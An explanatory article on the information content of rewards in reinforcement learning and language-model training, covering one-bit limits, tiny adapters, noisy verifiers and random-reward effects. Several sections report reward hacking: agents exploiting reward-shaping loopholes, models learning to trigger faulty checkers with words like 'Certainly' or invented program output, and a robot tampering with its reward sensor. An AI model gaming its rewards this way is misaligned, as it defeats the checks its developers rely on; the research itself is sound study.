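Exact access to the reward function helps an agent most when it has nothing else left to learn. *Does Zero-Shot Reinforcement Learning Exist?* (2022) defines the goal of zero-shot reinforcement learning as training an agent without rewards so that it can immediately perform well on any reward function it receives later. In a common design, the agent describes each state by a set of features and learns a good policy in advance for every reward function that is a weighted sum of those features. When it receives a reward function, it evaluates the function on stored states, finds the weights that fit best and runs the matching policy.

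*Task Inference Beyond Least Squares in Behavioral Foundation Models* (2026) notes that this policy is optimal if training has gone perfectly and the function is exactly a weighted sum of the features. In practice, *On Zero-Shot Reinforcement Learning* (2025) reports that one such method reached about 80% of the performance of agents trained fully on each task. An agent of this kind can read all of r̃, but it acts on the closest function its features can express. If no feature distinguishes lava from dirt, a penalty for lava in Alice's code will be lost or spread over both lava and dirt.

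Some rewards don't come as a function the agent can evaluate in advance. *Exploration and Online Transfer with Behavioral Foundation Models* (Bagot, Lefort and Matignon, 2026) gives the examples of electricity prices and live human feedback. The agent then has to act to find out what it is supposed to do. The paper's method directs it towards states whose features it has seen least, because those states provide the most information about the unknown reward weights.

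*Optimistic Task Inference for Behavior Foundation Models* (Rupf, Bagatella et al., 2025) measures how much an agent loses when it has to infer the reward function from the rewards it receives. The agent keeps a range of weights that fit the rewards so far and acts on the most promising ones. In theory, its total loss over n episodes compared with the right policy grows at most like d√n, so the average loss per episode shrinks towards zero. In tests on simulated robots, it identified the task within a handful of episodes and eventually matched or beat the standard method, which had used many more states labelled with rewards. For these agents, reading the function saves a few episodes at most. It would save more if each episode ended in a single pass or fail, which gives at most one bit of information.

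### Faster towards what?

In these ways, an agent learns only about r̃. Toro Icarte and colleagues say that reward machines do not, in general, solve the problem of badly designed rewards. In a simple reward machine, an event missing from the list cannot affect the reward. If the mail robot's programmer had left out the decorations, the robot would use counterfactual experiences to learn sooner to take the shortest route, which goes over the decorations. An agent that can read its reward function can also search it for loopholes.

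*Numeric Reward Machines* (Levina, Pappas and colleagues, 2024) describes a loophole that is easy to create by accident. To speed up learning, the designer gives the agent a small reward r whenever it gets closer to a target, and a larger reward R when it arrives. Agents with this kind of distance information did learn faster than agents with an ordinary reward machine. But if there are two targets in opposite corners of a grid, and reaching either one completes the task, every move brings the agent closer to one of them and so earns r. The paper shows that the agent is sure to prefer the shortest path only if r is less than R(1 − γ), which is 0.1 when R is 1 and the discount factor γ is 0.9.

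If a programmer sets r to 0.2 instead, an agent four moves from a target gets a discounted return of about 1.27 by going straight there. It can get almost 2 by pacing back and forth in the middle of the grid if the episode is long enough. An agent that can read the function and knows the grid can work this out before it moves, while one that sees only its rewards may take a while to discover it.

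## How much does each observed reward tell the agent?

An agent that sees only its rewards has to learn about r̃ one observation at a time. Language models now learn mathematics this way. The model writes an answer of perhaps several thousand tokens (words or pieces of words), and a program checks the final result and gives a reward of 1 or 0. The whole answer is one episode, and its reward carries at most one bit of information about r̃.

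### The one-bit limit

Developers usually train on such rewards with a policy gradient, a method that makes the actions of well-rewarded episodes more likely. Thinking Machines' *LoRA Without Regret*, a 2025 article by John Schulman and colleagues at an AI company, works out how much one update can reveal about the reward function. In its basic form, the update is

G = S × Adv

S is the direction of change in the model's parameters that would most quickly raise the probability of the episode that just happened. Adv, the advantage, is a single number equal to the reward minus a baseline, such as the average reward of several attempts at the same problem. Training moves the parameters along S if the advantage is positive and in the opposite direction if it is negative.

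Given the current model and everything that has happened in training so far,

I(G; r̃) ≤ I(S, Adv; r̃) = I(Adv; r̃ | S) ≤ H(Adv)

The first step uses the data-processing inequality. G can be computed from S and Adv, so it cannot contain more information about r̃ than they do together. The equality holds because the model writes its answer before it receives the reward, so S alone provides no new information about r̃. Finally, a quantity cannot provide more information than its entropy. If the advantage has B possible values, its entropy is at most log₂ B bits, which is 1 bit when B = 2.

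The blog post *sft v rl* (2025) explains why an update doesn't carry more information just because it may consist of billions of numbers, a question some researchers raised in the online debate that followed the article. Anyone who had the model and its answer could compute every number in S without knowing the reward. The reward determines only which way to move along S, and how far.

When the baseline is a group average, one advantage can take more than two values, because it also depends on the rewards of the other attempts. But 32 attempts still produce only 32 rewards, which carry at most 32 bits in total. Subtracting the average can destroy some of that information. If all 32 answers are right, or all 32 are wrong, every advantage is 0 and the parameters don't change.

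Thinking Machines trained a model on about 10,000 problems with 32 attempts at each, so the rewards carried at most 320,000 bits, or 40 kilobytes. The Chinese company DeepSeek trained its reasoning model R1-Zero for 10,400 steps, each with 32 questions and 16 attempts per question. That makes 5.3 million attempts, whose rewards carried at most 5.3 million bits, or about two thirds of a megabyte.

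Even these figures are too high if each problem has a single correct answer. The rewards for K attempts can then show only which of the model's different answers was right, or that none was. There are at most K + 1 possibilities, so *sft v rl* puts the limit at log₂(K + 1) bits. For 32 attempts this is 5.04 bits, and 10,000 problems give about 50,000 bits instead of 320,000. A model with no idea of the answer learns much less. If the answer is equally likely to be any whole number from 1 to 1,000, 32 different guesses give it 0.36 bits on average, because they are usually all wrong.

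The reward function for a set of mathematics problems is little more than an answer key, so these bits are about the answers to those particular problems. The developer wants a model that can solve other problems. The rewards help because methods that produce right answers to these problems tend to work on others too. A model that read the answer key would know r̃ exactly but might be no better at mathematics, which is a good reason to hide this kind of reward function from the agent.

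### Hard tasks pay badly

The entropy of a pass-or-fail reward depends on the pass rate, the share of attempts that succeed. Suppose the right answer is equally likely to be any of N possibilities. An agent that learns by trial and error makes one guess and finds out whether it was right, whereas in supervised learning a teacher shows the agent the answer.

| Possible answers | Pass rate | Bits from "right" or "wrong" | Bits from seeing the answer |
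|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 50% | 1 | 1 |
| 10 | 10% | 0.47 | 3.3 |
| 100 | 1% | 0.081 | 6.6 |
| 1,000 | 0.1% | 0.011 | 10 |
| 100,000 | 0.001% | 0.00018 | 16.6 |

With 100 possible answers, a correct guess gives the agent 6.6 bits, as much as seeing the answer, but it comes only once in a hundred attempts. Each wrong guess rules out one possibility and gives about 0.014 bits. *sft v rl* points out that collecting the model's own correct answers as examples for supervised learning doesn't avoid this problem, because the model needs about a hundred attempts to produce each example.

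The yield falls again as the agent improves. At a pass rate of 99% it is back to 0.081 bits, so it takes many episodes to turn a model that usually succeeds into one that almost always does. Developers can keep the yield up by choosing problems that the model solves about half the time and replacing them with harder ones as it improves. An agent that plays a game against a copy of itself wins about half its games however strong it becomes, so its yield stays high without developers having to choose new problems.

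An agent that never succeeds learns nothing from rewards. Tan, Du and Feng (2026), in *How Much Can a LoRA Adapter Memorize?*, showed this by planting two-digit secrets only in the answers of some of a language model's training records. Supervised training stored 92% of the bits in the secrets, while training with rewards stored none because the model hardly ever wrote a secret that could be reinforced.

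The one-bit limit also doesn't show how close a particular reward comes to it. Identifying a number between 1 and 1,024 takes 10 bits. A player who hears "too high" or "too low" can find it in about ten guesses, because each reply halves the range. A player who hears only "right" or "wrong" needs about 512 guesses on average, even though the same one-bit limit applies to each reply. *Empirically Validating the Information-Theoretic Gap Between SL and RL*, another blog post, tested a similar task in 60 small training runs. The results fitted the prediction that a learner needs one episode if it sees the number, but needs more episodes as the numbers get larger if it gets only a binary reward.

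### Bits per unit of compute

A language model is first pretrained to predict the next token in a huge collection of text. The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative's *The Extreme Inefficiency of RL for Frontier Models* (2025) compares the information in pretraining with the information in rewards. There are 50,000 to 100,000 possible tokens, so each one carries at most about 16 bits. This falls to about 11 bits once the model knows which tokens are common, and to around 3 for most of pretraining. As a rough check, the article assumes that GPT-4 has a trillion parameters, or about 30 trillion bits of storage. Dividing this by an assumed ten trillion tokens of training text also gives 3 bits per token.

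With rewards, the model gets its one bit only after writing a whole answer. The reasoning models of 2025 often wrote more than 10,000 tokens per problem, so they got less than 0.0001 bits per token. For tasks that would take a person an hour or more, such as research engineering, the article's guess is a million tokens per attempt. Training on such tasks would then provide roughly a millionth as much information per unit of computation as pretraining. Thinking Machines estimated about a thousandth, for episodes of thousands of tokens. The two estimates differ mainly because they assume different episode lengths, so the gap between training on rewards and pretraining grows as developers train models on longer tasks.

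All these numbers are upper bounds. A model may learn much less than its training data offers, and according to the Oxford article, much of the information in pretraining data is of little use, such as the exact wording of a hasty forum comment.

### A page of code or 16,000 episodes

Suppose r̃ is a program of 2,000 bytes. It holds at most 16,000 bits, and an agent that reads it gets them all at once. An agent that gains one bit per episode needs up to 16,000 episodes to identify the program. An agent that succeeds in only 1% of its attempts needs up to about 200,000. At one bit per episode, a language model that writes 10,000 tokens per episode would write 160 million tokens to collect the 16,000 bits, while the program itself would fit in fewer than 1,000 tokens.

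The agent may need fewer episodes than that, because the program's length is only an upper bound and the agent can act well without knowing the whole function. But it rarely learns a full bit per episode, and a policy gradient doesn't select episodes by how much they would reveal about r̃. If Alice's robot has learned to stay on the dirt, thousands more trips along the same path will reveal almost nothing about how her program scores grass.

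A thumbs up or thumbs down from Alice also carries at most one bit, so her ratings inform the agent no faster per episode than a pass-or-fail reward. However, they can include information that isn't in r̃.

### Learning with thirteen numbers

If rewards provide so few bits, a model should need little room to store what it learns from them. Thinking Machines tested this with LoRA, a method that freezes the model's original weights and trains a small add-on called an adapter. For each large table of weights, the adapter contains two thin tables whose product is added to the original. The width of the thin tables is called the rank.

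The smallest possible adapter for the 8-billion-parameter model Llama 3.1, which has rank 1, contains about 3 million parameters. Earlier research found that neural networks can store about 2 bits per parameter, so this adapter can store about 6 million bits, almost twenty times the 320,000 bits in the rewards. In reinforcement learning on two sets of mathematics problems, training this adapter worked as well as training all the model's weights. But in supervised learning on large datasets, low-rank adapters did worse than full training as they reached their capacity.

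Tan and colleagues later measured directly how much information adapters can store, by training them to memorise random sequences of tokens. Random sequences are unpredictable, so the model must have stored whatever it could predict after training. LoRA adapters stored between 2 and 3.4 bits per trainable parameter.

The rank-1 adapter had space to spare, so it was a gentle test. Morris, Mireshghallah and colleagues (2026), in *Learning to Reason in 13 Parameters*, went much further. Their method, TinyLoRA, fixes a few random ways of changing each table of weights in advance. Training sets only how much of each change to apply, and all the tables can share the same settings. They trained a 7-billion-parameter model, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, on GSM8K, a collection of school-level word problems, and compared rewards with supervised learning from written solutions:

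| Trained parameters | Accuracy with rewards | Accuracy with supervised learning |
|---|---|---|
| None | 76% | 76% |
| 13 | 91% | 83% |
| 120 | 95% | 84% |

Thirteen parameters take up 26 bytes, or 208 bits. The random changes don't depend on the reward function, so they hold no information about it, and everything the model retained from its rewards had to fit into those 208 bits. Choosing the best of seven learning rates could add just under three more. Training made three passes through 7,500 problems with four attempts at each, which gave 90,000 rewards of at most one bit each. The model could have kept no more than a quarter of one percent of those 90,000 bits.

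The size of the improvement depends on the starting point. In a second set-up, with different prompts and harder training problems, the same model scored 88% on GSM8K before any training and 92% after training 13 parameters. Its average over six mathematics tests rose from 40.3% to 50.1%, about two thirds of the gain from training all 7.6 billion parameters. Llama models needed around ten times as many trained parameters as Qwen models, and the Llama models barely improved with fewer than five. Morris and colleagues mention that Qwen may have seen similar problems during pretraining.

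Kulkarni, Sartor and colleagues (2026), in *How Low Can You Go*, trained between one and four parameters in ten models from four families. They replaced the policy gradient with a search that tries a setting, counts how many problems the model solves, and uses all the results so far to choose the next setting. The search generally matched or beat the policy gradient. When they trained and tested models of 7 to 8 billion parameters on their single most likely answers, the search passed the policy gradient's final accuracy after about 2,000 answers on average, compared with the 101,000 the policy gradient had used. Each answer was marked right or wrong, which provides at most one bit, so at most about 2,000 bits were enough. The search tries each problem only once per setting because repeated attempts at the same problem give overlapping information.

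These experiments all used mathematics. *The Low-Rank Structure of VLA Reinforcement Learning* (2026) reports a similar pattern in models that control robots, where simple changes to a small part of the network held most of what the models learned through reinforcement learning.

### Why so few bits can be enough

A couple of thousand rewards can noticeably improve a model, even if they carry a millionth as much information as text, because each reward concerns only whether the attempt succeeded. A written solution contains thousands of bits, but most concern its wording, and nothing in it marks the steps that matter. Morris and colleagues argue that repeated sampling makes the reward signal clearer, because features that lead to success keep turning up with high rewards, while the effects of irrelevant features cancel out. Tan and colleagues' measurements fit this account. When they trained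 an adapter to add three-digit numbers, it stored about three times as much information specific to its training examples under supervised learning as under reinforcement learning, at the same accuracy.

Pretraining also gives the model a great deal of knowledge before it receives its first reward. If the model has learned a thousand ways to approach a problem, ten bits are enough to pick out the best one, although describing it from scratch might take millions. Morris and colleagues suggest that the knowledge needed for GSM8K was already in the model and that training mainly changed its style, for example by making its answers longer. According to *Rethinking RL for LLM Reasoning* (2026), the useful changes affect only a small share of the tokens, and the original model's uncertainty predicts where they occur.

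The bound still holds. It limits how much an episode can reveal about the reward function, but not how much an agent can improve per bit, so a few bits can be enough for a large improvement. Whether they are depends on how many bits separate the model's present behaviour from the behaviour that earns high rewards.

In some problems that number is large. *An Information-Theoretic Definition for Open-Ended Learning* (2026) describes a choice problem in which every unit of expected reward requires at least 2.9 bits of information about an unknown quantity, so the agent's information limits its performance. A language model that had to learn English from pass-or-fail rewards would also need an enormous number of bits, and it would almost never pass, so each episode would give it very little information.

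*Demystifying Reinforcement Learning Post-Training of Language Models* (2026) examined this limit in a controlled sequence-generation task. With ordinary sparse rewards, training could not take a model beyond the limits set by its starting point. But rewards that were frequent and accurate enough could teach the model behaviour it had almost no chance of producing before training.

Prior knowledge can also reduce the number of bits needed to convey r*. A model that has read a great deal about people may need only a few to work out what Alice means. But policy gradient training uses bits to select whatever scores well on r̃, even if the model has read many warnings about lava.

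### Getting more from an episode

The simplest way to give an agent more information is to give it more rewards. If each of the T steps in an episode earns its own pass or fail, the most the agent can learn per episode rises from 1 bit to T bits. Suppose an agent has to guess a random string of 20 zeros and ones. If it receives a mark for every digit, it knows the whole string after one episode. If it receives only one mark for the entire string, right or wrong, the first episode gives it about 0.00002 bits.

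A final reward can also have more than two values. A score stored as a 32-bit number could in principle carry 32 bits, but according to the Oxford article, a model probably couldn't extract more than a few useful bits.

Thinking Machines also note that the one-bit figure may apply only to policy gradients. A model-based agent learns to predict the result of each action, so it can learn from everything it observes, even in episodes where it fails. But the extra information is mostly about the world. If an episode has a single pass-or-fail reward and the world's response doesn't depend on r̃, no algorithm can learn more than one bit about r̃ from that episode. The derivation above still holds with the whole episode in place of S. A model-based robot that fails to reach the target may still learn that mud is slippery, which helps it plan whatever the reward function is.

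Posterior sampling is a method of this kind. The agent keeps a probability for each possible combination of rewards and rules of movement. Before each episode, it draws one combination according to these probabilities and follows the best policy for it. Afterward, it updates the probabilities using every reward and move it observed. Goo and Hong (2026) proved in *Minimax-Optimality of Posterior Sampling for Reinforcement Learning* that over K episodes the agent's total loss compared with the best policy is at most about √(SAH³K), where S, A and H are again the numbers of states, actions and steps. Ignoring logarithms and terms that matter less as K grows, no algorithm can improve on this in the worst case. The average loss per episode falls to ε after about SAH³/ε² episodes, the same number that an agent needs when it explores with a known reward function.

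Their proof also covers agents whose initial beliefs are linked, like the robot that could learn about mud from the program's line for sand.

### Rewards that teach quickly

Some researchers use "informative" for a reward function that helps an agent learn quickly, which has little to do with bits about the objective. Devidze, Kamalaruban and Singla (2024), in *Informativeness of Reward Functions in Reinforcement Learning*, imagine a teacher who already knows a good policy, the target policy, and chooses rewards that will bring the learner to it as fast as possible. They define the informativeness of a reward function R by how good the learner's policy would be after one update with R. For a learner that looks one step ahead, this leads to a simple measure, the average over the learner's own steps of

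μ(s) × π(a|s) × [A(s, a) − Ā(s)] × [R(s, a) − R̄(s)]

Here μ(s) is how often the target policy visits state s, and π(a|s) is the probability that the learner takes action a there. A(s, a) is how much better or worse that action is than following the target policy, judged by the original reward function. The bars mark averages over the learner's current choices. R scores highly if it gives above-average rewards to actions with above-average A(s, a), especially in states the target policy visits often.

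Suppose a robot at a single junction goes left or right with equal probability, and left is worse by 1. If the original reward function gives no reward until much later, both moves earn 0 now and the function's informativeness is 0. A function that gives 1 for right and −1 for left has an informativeness of 0.25. Rewards of 10 and −10 raise this to 2.5, although an agent that reads either function learns the same thing, that right is better. Once the robot always goes right, the measure drops to 0 for every reward function, because the robot has nothing left to learn at the junction.

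Since the measure depends on the learner's current behavior, the teacher can keep adjusting the rewards. Devidze and colleagues prove that, in a simplified setting, this leads a learner that always takes the action with the highest immediate reward to an optimal policy. The number of rounds it needs grows with the number of actions, not the number of states. They also tested the method in two small simulated worlds. In one, an agent had 30 steps to find its way through four rooms, and only the final move at the goal earned a reward. Over 40 runs, agents learned significantly faster with the adaptive rewards than with the original reward or with rewards designed once at the start.

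The doctoral thesis *Reward Design for Reinforcement Learning Agents* (Devidze, 2024) treats informativeness as separate from invariance, the property that the new rewards still favour the policies the original function favoured. Neither property shows that the original function was right. If Alice's teacher program takes its target policy from her r̃, which gives lava a 0, the most informative rewards will be the ones that lead the robot into the lava soonest.

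## What do noise and bias in the rewards cost?

An agent needs more rewards to learn from when some of them are wrong, and with some kinds of error no number of rewards is enough. In *Delay, Plateau, or Collapse*, Egashira, Vero and colleagues (2026) separate random errors from systematic ones. A random error depends only on the correct reward and on chance, while a systematic error depends on the situation or on what the agent did. If a loose wire flips one in ten of the robot's rewards on every kind of ground, the errors are random and the robot can average over them. If the camera registers wet gravel as mud, the error is systematic, and the robot gets the same wrong reward however many times it looks at that gravel.

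### Flipped rewards

Suppose the robot wants to know which of two routes reaches the target more often. A success earns 1 and a failure 0, but the wire flips each reward with probability e. On a route that succeeds with probability p, the average observed reward is

q = p(1 − e) + (1 − p)e = e + (1 − 2e)p

If the success rates of the two routes differ by d, their average rewards differ by only (1 − 2e)d. An average over n trips typically misses its long-run value by √(q(1 − q)/n), and the robot can tell the routes apart once this error is well below the difference. The number of trips it needs is therefore proportional to

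q(1 − q) / [(1 − 2e)² d²]

For routes that succeed about half the time, q(1 − q) is about 1/4 with or without flips, so the flips multiply the number of trips needed by 1/(1 − 2e)². The robot needs about 1.6 times as many trips at e = 0.1, 6 times at 0.3, 25 times at 0.4 and 100 times at 0.45. At 0.5 the rewards carry no information. The binary channel formula gives the same scaling, since a reward carries about 0.72(1 − 2e)² bits when e is near one half.

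Reward flips slow learning more on hard tasks. If the routes succeed only 1% of the time, flips at e = 0.1 also raise q(1 − q) almost tenfold, and the robot needs about 15 times as many trips as it would without flips. More than nine in ten of the successes it records are mistakes.

Random flips can also change which policy looks best. Suppose a robot earns a reward of 1 for a step that reaches the target and 0 for any other step, and the episode ends at the target or after 30 steps. If each reward is flipped with probability e = 0.1, a robot that reaches the target on its fifth step collects 4 × 0.1 + 0.9 = 1.3 on average, while one that wanders for all 30 steps without reaching it collects 30 × 0.1 = 3.

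### Correcting for known errors

An agent that knows the error rate can undo this shift. Wang, Liu and Li (2018), in *Reinforcement Learning with Perturbed Rewards*, replace each observed reward with a surrogate whose average equals the true reward. For rewards of 0 and 1, the surrogate is

(observed reward − ρ⁺) / (1 − ρ⁺ − ρ⁻)

where ρ⁺ is the false-positive rate, the chance that a true 0 shows up as 1, and ρ⁻ is the false-negative rate, the chance of the reverse. If both are 0.1, the agent counts an observed 1 as 1.125 and an observed 0 as −0.125. A true 1 then averages 0.9 × 1.125 − 0.1 × 0.125 = 1, and a true 0 averages 0. The wandering robot now gets nothing on average.

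The correction removes the shift but leaves the scatter. At e = 0.4 the surrogate rewards are 3 and −2, so individual rewards vary widely around the true value. For Q-learning with surrogate rewards, Wang and colleagues prove that noise multiplies their bound on the number of samples by 1/det(C)², where C is the table of probabilities that each true reward turns into each observed one. For symmetric flips det(C) is 1 − 2e, so the factor is 1/(1 − 2e)², with the same square as before.

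One experiment uses CartPole, in which an agent balances a pole on a simulated cart and earns 1 per step for up to 200 steps. When 70% of the rewards turn into −1, the average reward per step is −0.4, so an agent that maximises the observed total should drop the pole at once. One deep Q-learning agent scored 11.8 with the noisy rewards and 195.2 with corrected ones.

An agent that doesn't know the error rates can estimate them by observing the same action in the same state many times, treating the majority value as the truth and counting the exceptions. On five Atari games, this raised average scores by 84.6% at an error rate of 10% and by 80.8% at 30%, although at 30% the score fell in Seaquest and, very slightly, in Phoenix. The method works only if the true rewards stay the same from one visit to the next and the errors are random. A majority vote can't correct an error that recurs on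 every visit, such as a camera's misreading of wet gravel.

### Imperfect checkers

The programs that mark a language model's answers make both kinds of error. Here r* is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, and r̃ is the checker's mark. *Checking the Checkers* (Gupta and Joshi, 2026) surveys 58 studies of such errors. Programs that compare answers with a key mostly err by rejecting right answers, such as "0.5" when the key has "1/2". On MATH-500, a set of 500 competition problems, one such program had a false-negative rate of 10.4% and no false positives. A language model that judged the same kind of answers had a false-positive rate of 33.6%.

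If the errors are random, the two error rates combine into one number, J = 1 − ρ⁺ − ρ⁻, which is 1 − 2e for symmetric flips. In *Rate or Fate?*, Rad, Filom and colleagues (2026) model training as competition between right and wrong answers. Wrong answers die out if J is positive and take over if it is negative, and the model drifts if J is zero. In this idealised model, noise slows training but doesn't lower the final accuracy as long as J stays positive. Training Qwen-2.5-3B on Python problems reproduced the turning point at J = 0.

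Researchers disagree about whether noise only slows training. El Mansouri, Izzati and colleagues (2025), in *Noise-corrected GRPO*, point out that developers often add a penalty for moving away from the original model. Noise weakens the effect of the rewards but not of the penalty, so training settles at a lower accuracy however long it runs. *Quantifying Empirical Compute-Supervision Tradeoffs in RLVR* tested the prediction that noise only slows training on two small Qwen2.5 models, and the gap in accuracy persisted even when the models made many more attempts per problem. Gupta and Joshi reconcile the theories by showing that they rest on different assumptions, as the recovery that Rad and colleagues predict holds only without the penalty.

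El Mansouri and colleagues apply the surrogate formula to language models. There is a catch, because the common training method GRPO divides each group's advantages by their standard deviation, which cancels the correction. They therefore use a version without that division, or estimate what the standard deviation would have been without noise. These are the accuracies on GSM8K for the version without the division, before and after correction:

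| False positives, false negatives | J | Qwen3-0.6B | Llama-3.2-1B |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1 | 74.3% | 65.7% |
| 10%, 20% | 0.7 | 69.4% → 71.2% | 59.8% → 71.0% |
| 20%, 30% | 0.5 | 65.9% → 70.6% | 53.0% → 68.5% |
| 30%, 40% | 0.3 | 62.2% → 68.3% | 50.2% → 54.7% |
| 40%, 50% | 0.1 | 48.4% → 56.3% | 35.0% → 38.5% |

By the data-processing inequality, the correction can't add information about which answers are right. In this version of the algorithm it multiplies every advantage by 1/J, which restores the balance between the rewards and the penalty. Researchers do add information if they have to estimate the error rates, because they need problems with trusted answers. El Mansouri and colleagues used about 1,500 such problems to test one reward model, AceMath-7B-RM, and found a false-positive rate of 2% and a false-negative rate of 39%. Correcting for these errors raised Llama's accuracy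 from 52.5% to 59.2%.

Cai, Wang and Liu (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning With Verifiable Yet Noisy Rewards Under Imperfect Verifiers*, derive a similar correction from both error rates, and a second one that needs only the false-negative rate. A small model can estimate that rate by rechecking about a tenth of the rejected answers. In a test where the checker rejected correct answers written in certain formats, Gupta and Joshi report a score of 31.2 with this correction and 20.4 without it. With real checkers, the gain was 1.2 to 2.8 points.

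A single pair of error rates may also misdescribe a checker's mistakes. *Multilingual Verifier Bias in RLVR* (2026) considers a checker that misses more right answers in one language than in another, so no single correction fits every language. When Zhu and Kang replaced the answer key with a model's own typical mistakes, the second of Cai and colleagues' corrections failed even with the true error rates. For checkers whose rejections are more trustworthy than their acceptances, *Negative-Only Policy Optimization for One-Sided Verifiable Rewards* (2026) proposes treating rejections as reliable and acceptances as only "not yet refuted". How much an agent can then learn depends on how many wrong answers the checker rejects. Public tests caught 82–91% of faulty programs, but a language model that checked its own olympiad answers caught only 9–13% of the wrong ones.

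### Better scores from random rewards

In the table, Llama did better with noisy, corrected rewards (71.0%) than with perfect ones (65.7%), which is odd because the noisy rewards contain less information. El Mansouri and colleagues suggest that the correction also acts as regularisation, which helps the model generalise.

In 2025, Shao and colleagues trained models with rewards assigned at random. The advantage is then unrelated to the answer, so the average of S × Adv is zero and training should not improve accuracy. Yet the accuracy of Qwen2.5-Math-7B on MATH-500 rose by 21.4 points, compared with 29.1 with correct rewards. Llama and OLMo2 models improved little or got worse. *Reasoning or Memorization?* (2025) found the same difference between Qwen and Llama, and the Qwen model also improved when it was rewarded for wrong answers.

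Shao and colleagues suspected that random updates improved the model's mathematics because of clipping, which limits how far one update can change the probability of an action. Clipping treats likely and unlikely actions differently, so random updates need not cancel out and may strengthen whatever the model already tends to do. This model tends to reason in the style of computer code, which happens to help with mathematics.

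*Reasoning or Memorization?* attributes the apparent improvement to contamination, meaning that the test problems were in the training data. Given the first 60% of each MATH-500 problem, Qwen2.5-Math-7B reconstructed the rest for 54.6% of the problems, while Llama-3.1-8B did so for 3.8%. On newly generated arithmetic problems, only correct rewards gave steady gains. Part of the apparent improvement also came from the official chat template, which had lowered the Qwen model's score before training. Training mostly brought the score back to what it was without the template.

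*Exploration vs Exploitation* (2025) disputes the first explanation, arguing that clipping has too small an effect. It argues instead that an accurate model produces few wrong answers for random rewards to reinforce by accident, so training harms it less.

Mao, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Probe with Participation Trophies*, tested that idea by giving two versions of OLMo-2, saved at different points in its development, the same answers and the same random rewards, so the number of accidentally rewarded mistakes was identical. Over 16 runs with the earlier version's answers, the later version gained 4.5 points on average and the earlier one gained 0.6. With the later version's answers, the gains were 13.7 and 2.9 points respectively. The problems were new and synthetic, so memorised test answers can't be the whole explanation either.

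In another experiment, Mao and colleagues replaced the questions with random tokens but kept the instruction to solve a math problem step by step. Accuracy in the best of 32 runs rose from 20.5% to 68.5%. Without the instruction, no run got above 23%. They conclude that the later model already had the ability and that training made it easier to use. However, choosing the best of 32 runs by accuracy can add up to 5 bits of information about the right answers, so the averages are fairer evidence than the best runs, which overstate what happens without feedback.

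The cause remains open, but improvement after training doesn't show that the reward conveyed information about the task, because a model can also improve when its rewards are set by a coin toss. Correct rewards raised Qwen2.5-Math-7B's score by 29.1 points, 7.7 more than random rewards did, and the 7.7 is the better guide to what the correct rewards contributed. Gupta and Joshi recommend comparing against random rewards, testing several model families, and using test problems newer than the model. Of the 46 studies in their survey that trained a model, 44 used Qwen. Morris and colleagues' largest gains from 13 parameters also came from a Qwen model, so the content of the rewards may not account for all of those gains.

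A rising training reward is even weaker evidence. *When the Reward Suite Is Leaky* (2026) trained models with program tests that let some faulty code through. This inflated the training reward by 8.37 points, with no matching difference on new problems.

### Errors an agent can learn to trigger

The faulty tests did little harm because the model didn't learn to exploit them. Egashira and colleagues studied what happens when a model does. They trained Qwen3-1.7B and OLMo3-7B to add and subtract decimals, using a checker they had altered in known ways, and tracked true accuracy alongside the reward.

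Moderate random errors in the rewards delayed learning but barely changed final performance. A checker that rejected every correct answer written in English had the same effect. Qwen learned to answer in Chinese, and OLMo added repetitive words that made the language detector misidentify the language.

Systematic false positives were worse. When the checker also accepted any answer that contained the word "Certainly", accuracy levelled off at 64.3%, compared with 85.6% for a correct checker. The model began its answers with the word, but its arithmetic was still mostly sound. When the trigger word was "python", accuracy fell to 0.6%, because the model began writing something like a program and inventing its output. The outcome depended on how often the trigger word appeared at the start and on whether answers that contained it were better or worse than average.

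A checker's initial error rate was a poor predictor of training results. One checker accepted answers that were too high or too low by up to a certain margin, and another accepted such errors in only one direction. The second made fewer errors at first but led to worse results, probably because it pushed the model steadily in one direction.

Such a reward also carries almost no information once nearly every answer passes. Using a correct checker at every tenth step was enough to rescue training in the milder cases. Egashira and colleagues had to use it at every second step to prevent a collapse, and even then the model usually kept producing the trigger.

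### When the agent can't tell which rewards are wrong

Everitt, Krakovna and colleagues (2017), in *Reinforcement Learning with a Corrupted Reward Channel*, describe systematic errors in general terms. Their *corrupt reward MDP* has states, actions, rules of movement and a true reward function with values between 0 and 1. To these it adds a corruption function C, so that in state s, with true reward r, the agent observes Cₛ(r). In one of their examples, a house robot finds that standing in the shower short-circuits its reward sensor. In the shower, C returns 1 whatever the true reward is. (An agent that tampers with its own reward fits the same definition.)

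If the true rewards and the corruption can be anything at all, no agent can do well in every world. The proof pairs any world with a mirror image, in which every true reward r becomes 1 − r and the corruption function reverses that change before applying the original corruption. The agent observes the same rewards in both worlds, so it behaves the same way in both, and its true returns over t steps in the two worlds add up to t. Everitt and colleagues measure an agent by its regret, the shortfall from the best possible policy. Their "no free lunch" theorem states that every agent's worst-case regret is at least half that of the worst possible agent. The house robot, for example, might decide that the shower reward is corrupt and bake cakes instead, but the cake rewards could be the corrupt ones.

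An agent can lose a lot of reward even when few states are corrupt. If at most two states out of 100 are corrupt, an agent that knows this and tries to allow for it can still lose 0.99 per step, out of a possible 1. This is because it settles on the state that looks best, which may be one of the corrupt states.

The agent can't check a state's reward from elsewhere because it can observe that reward only from inside the state. Suppose there are two states, each with a true reward of 0 or 1, and at most one is corrupt. The agent sees 0 in the first and 1 in the second. The true rewards could be 0 and 1, but also 0 and 0 if the second state is corrupt, or 1 and 1 if the first is. If the agent could instead observe both rewards from either state and got 0 and 1 each time, those would have to be the true rewards, because any other answer would require both states to be corrupt.

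More generally, with at most q corrupt states, the agent can learn a state's reward if it can observe it from a state known to be safe or from more than 2q states. In the second case, at most q observations are wrong, so the majority is right. If heat disturbs the robot's sensor only on lava, the correct readings of the lava from dirt, grass and gravel will outnumber the wrong one from the lava itself. Everitt and colleagues note that human evaluations, demonstrations and stories can serve the same purpose, because an agent can learn from them about situations it isn't in.

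The vote works because the errors depend on where the agent observes a state from. If a state looks equally good from everywhere but is worse than it looks, the agent cannot detect the error.

### Raters who share a mistake

Ratings from people run into the same limit when the raters are wrong about the same things. Suppose that ten people rate mud for Alice's robot. There is a 10% chance that they all misjudge what she wants, perhaps because they read the same misleading instructions, and each rater also makes a slip one time in ten. A single rating is then wrong 18% of the time and carries 0.32 bits. If all those errors were independent, enough ratings would reveal Alice's view almost perfectly, for a full bit. But these ratings form a chain:

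Alice's view → the raters' shared opinion → ratings

With more ratings, the slips average out and the robot learns the shared opinion. That opinion carries only 0.531 bits about Alice's view, so even a million ratings can't provide more. The shared opinion limits the information in the ratings, just as r̃ limits the information in samples of its output.

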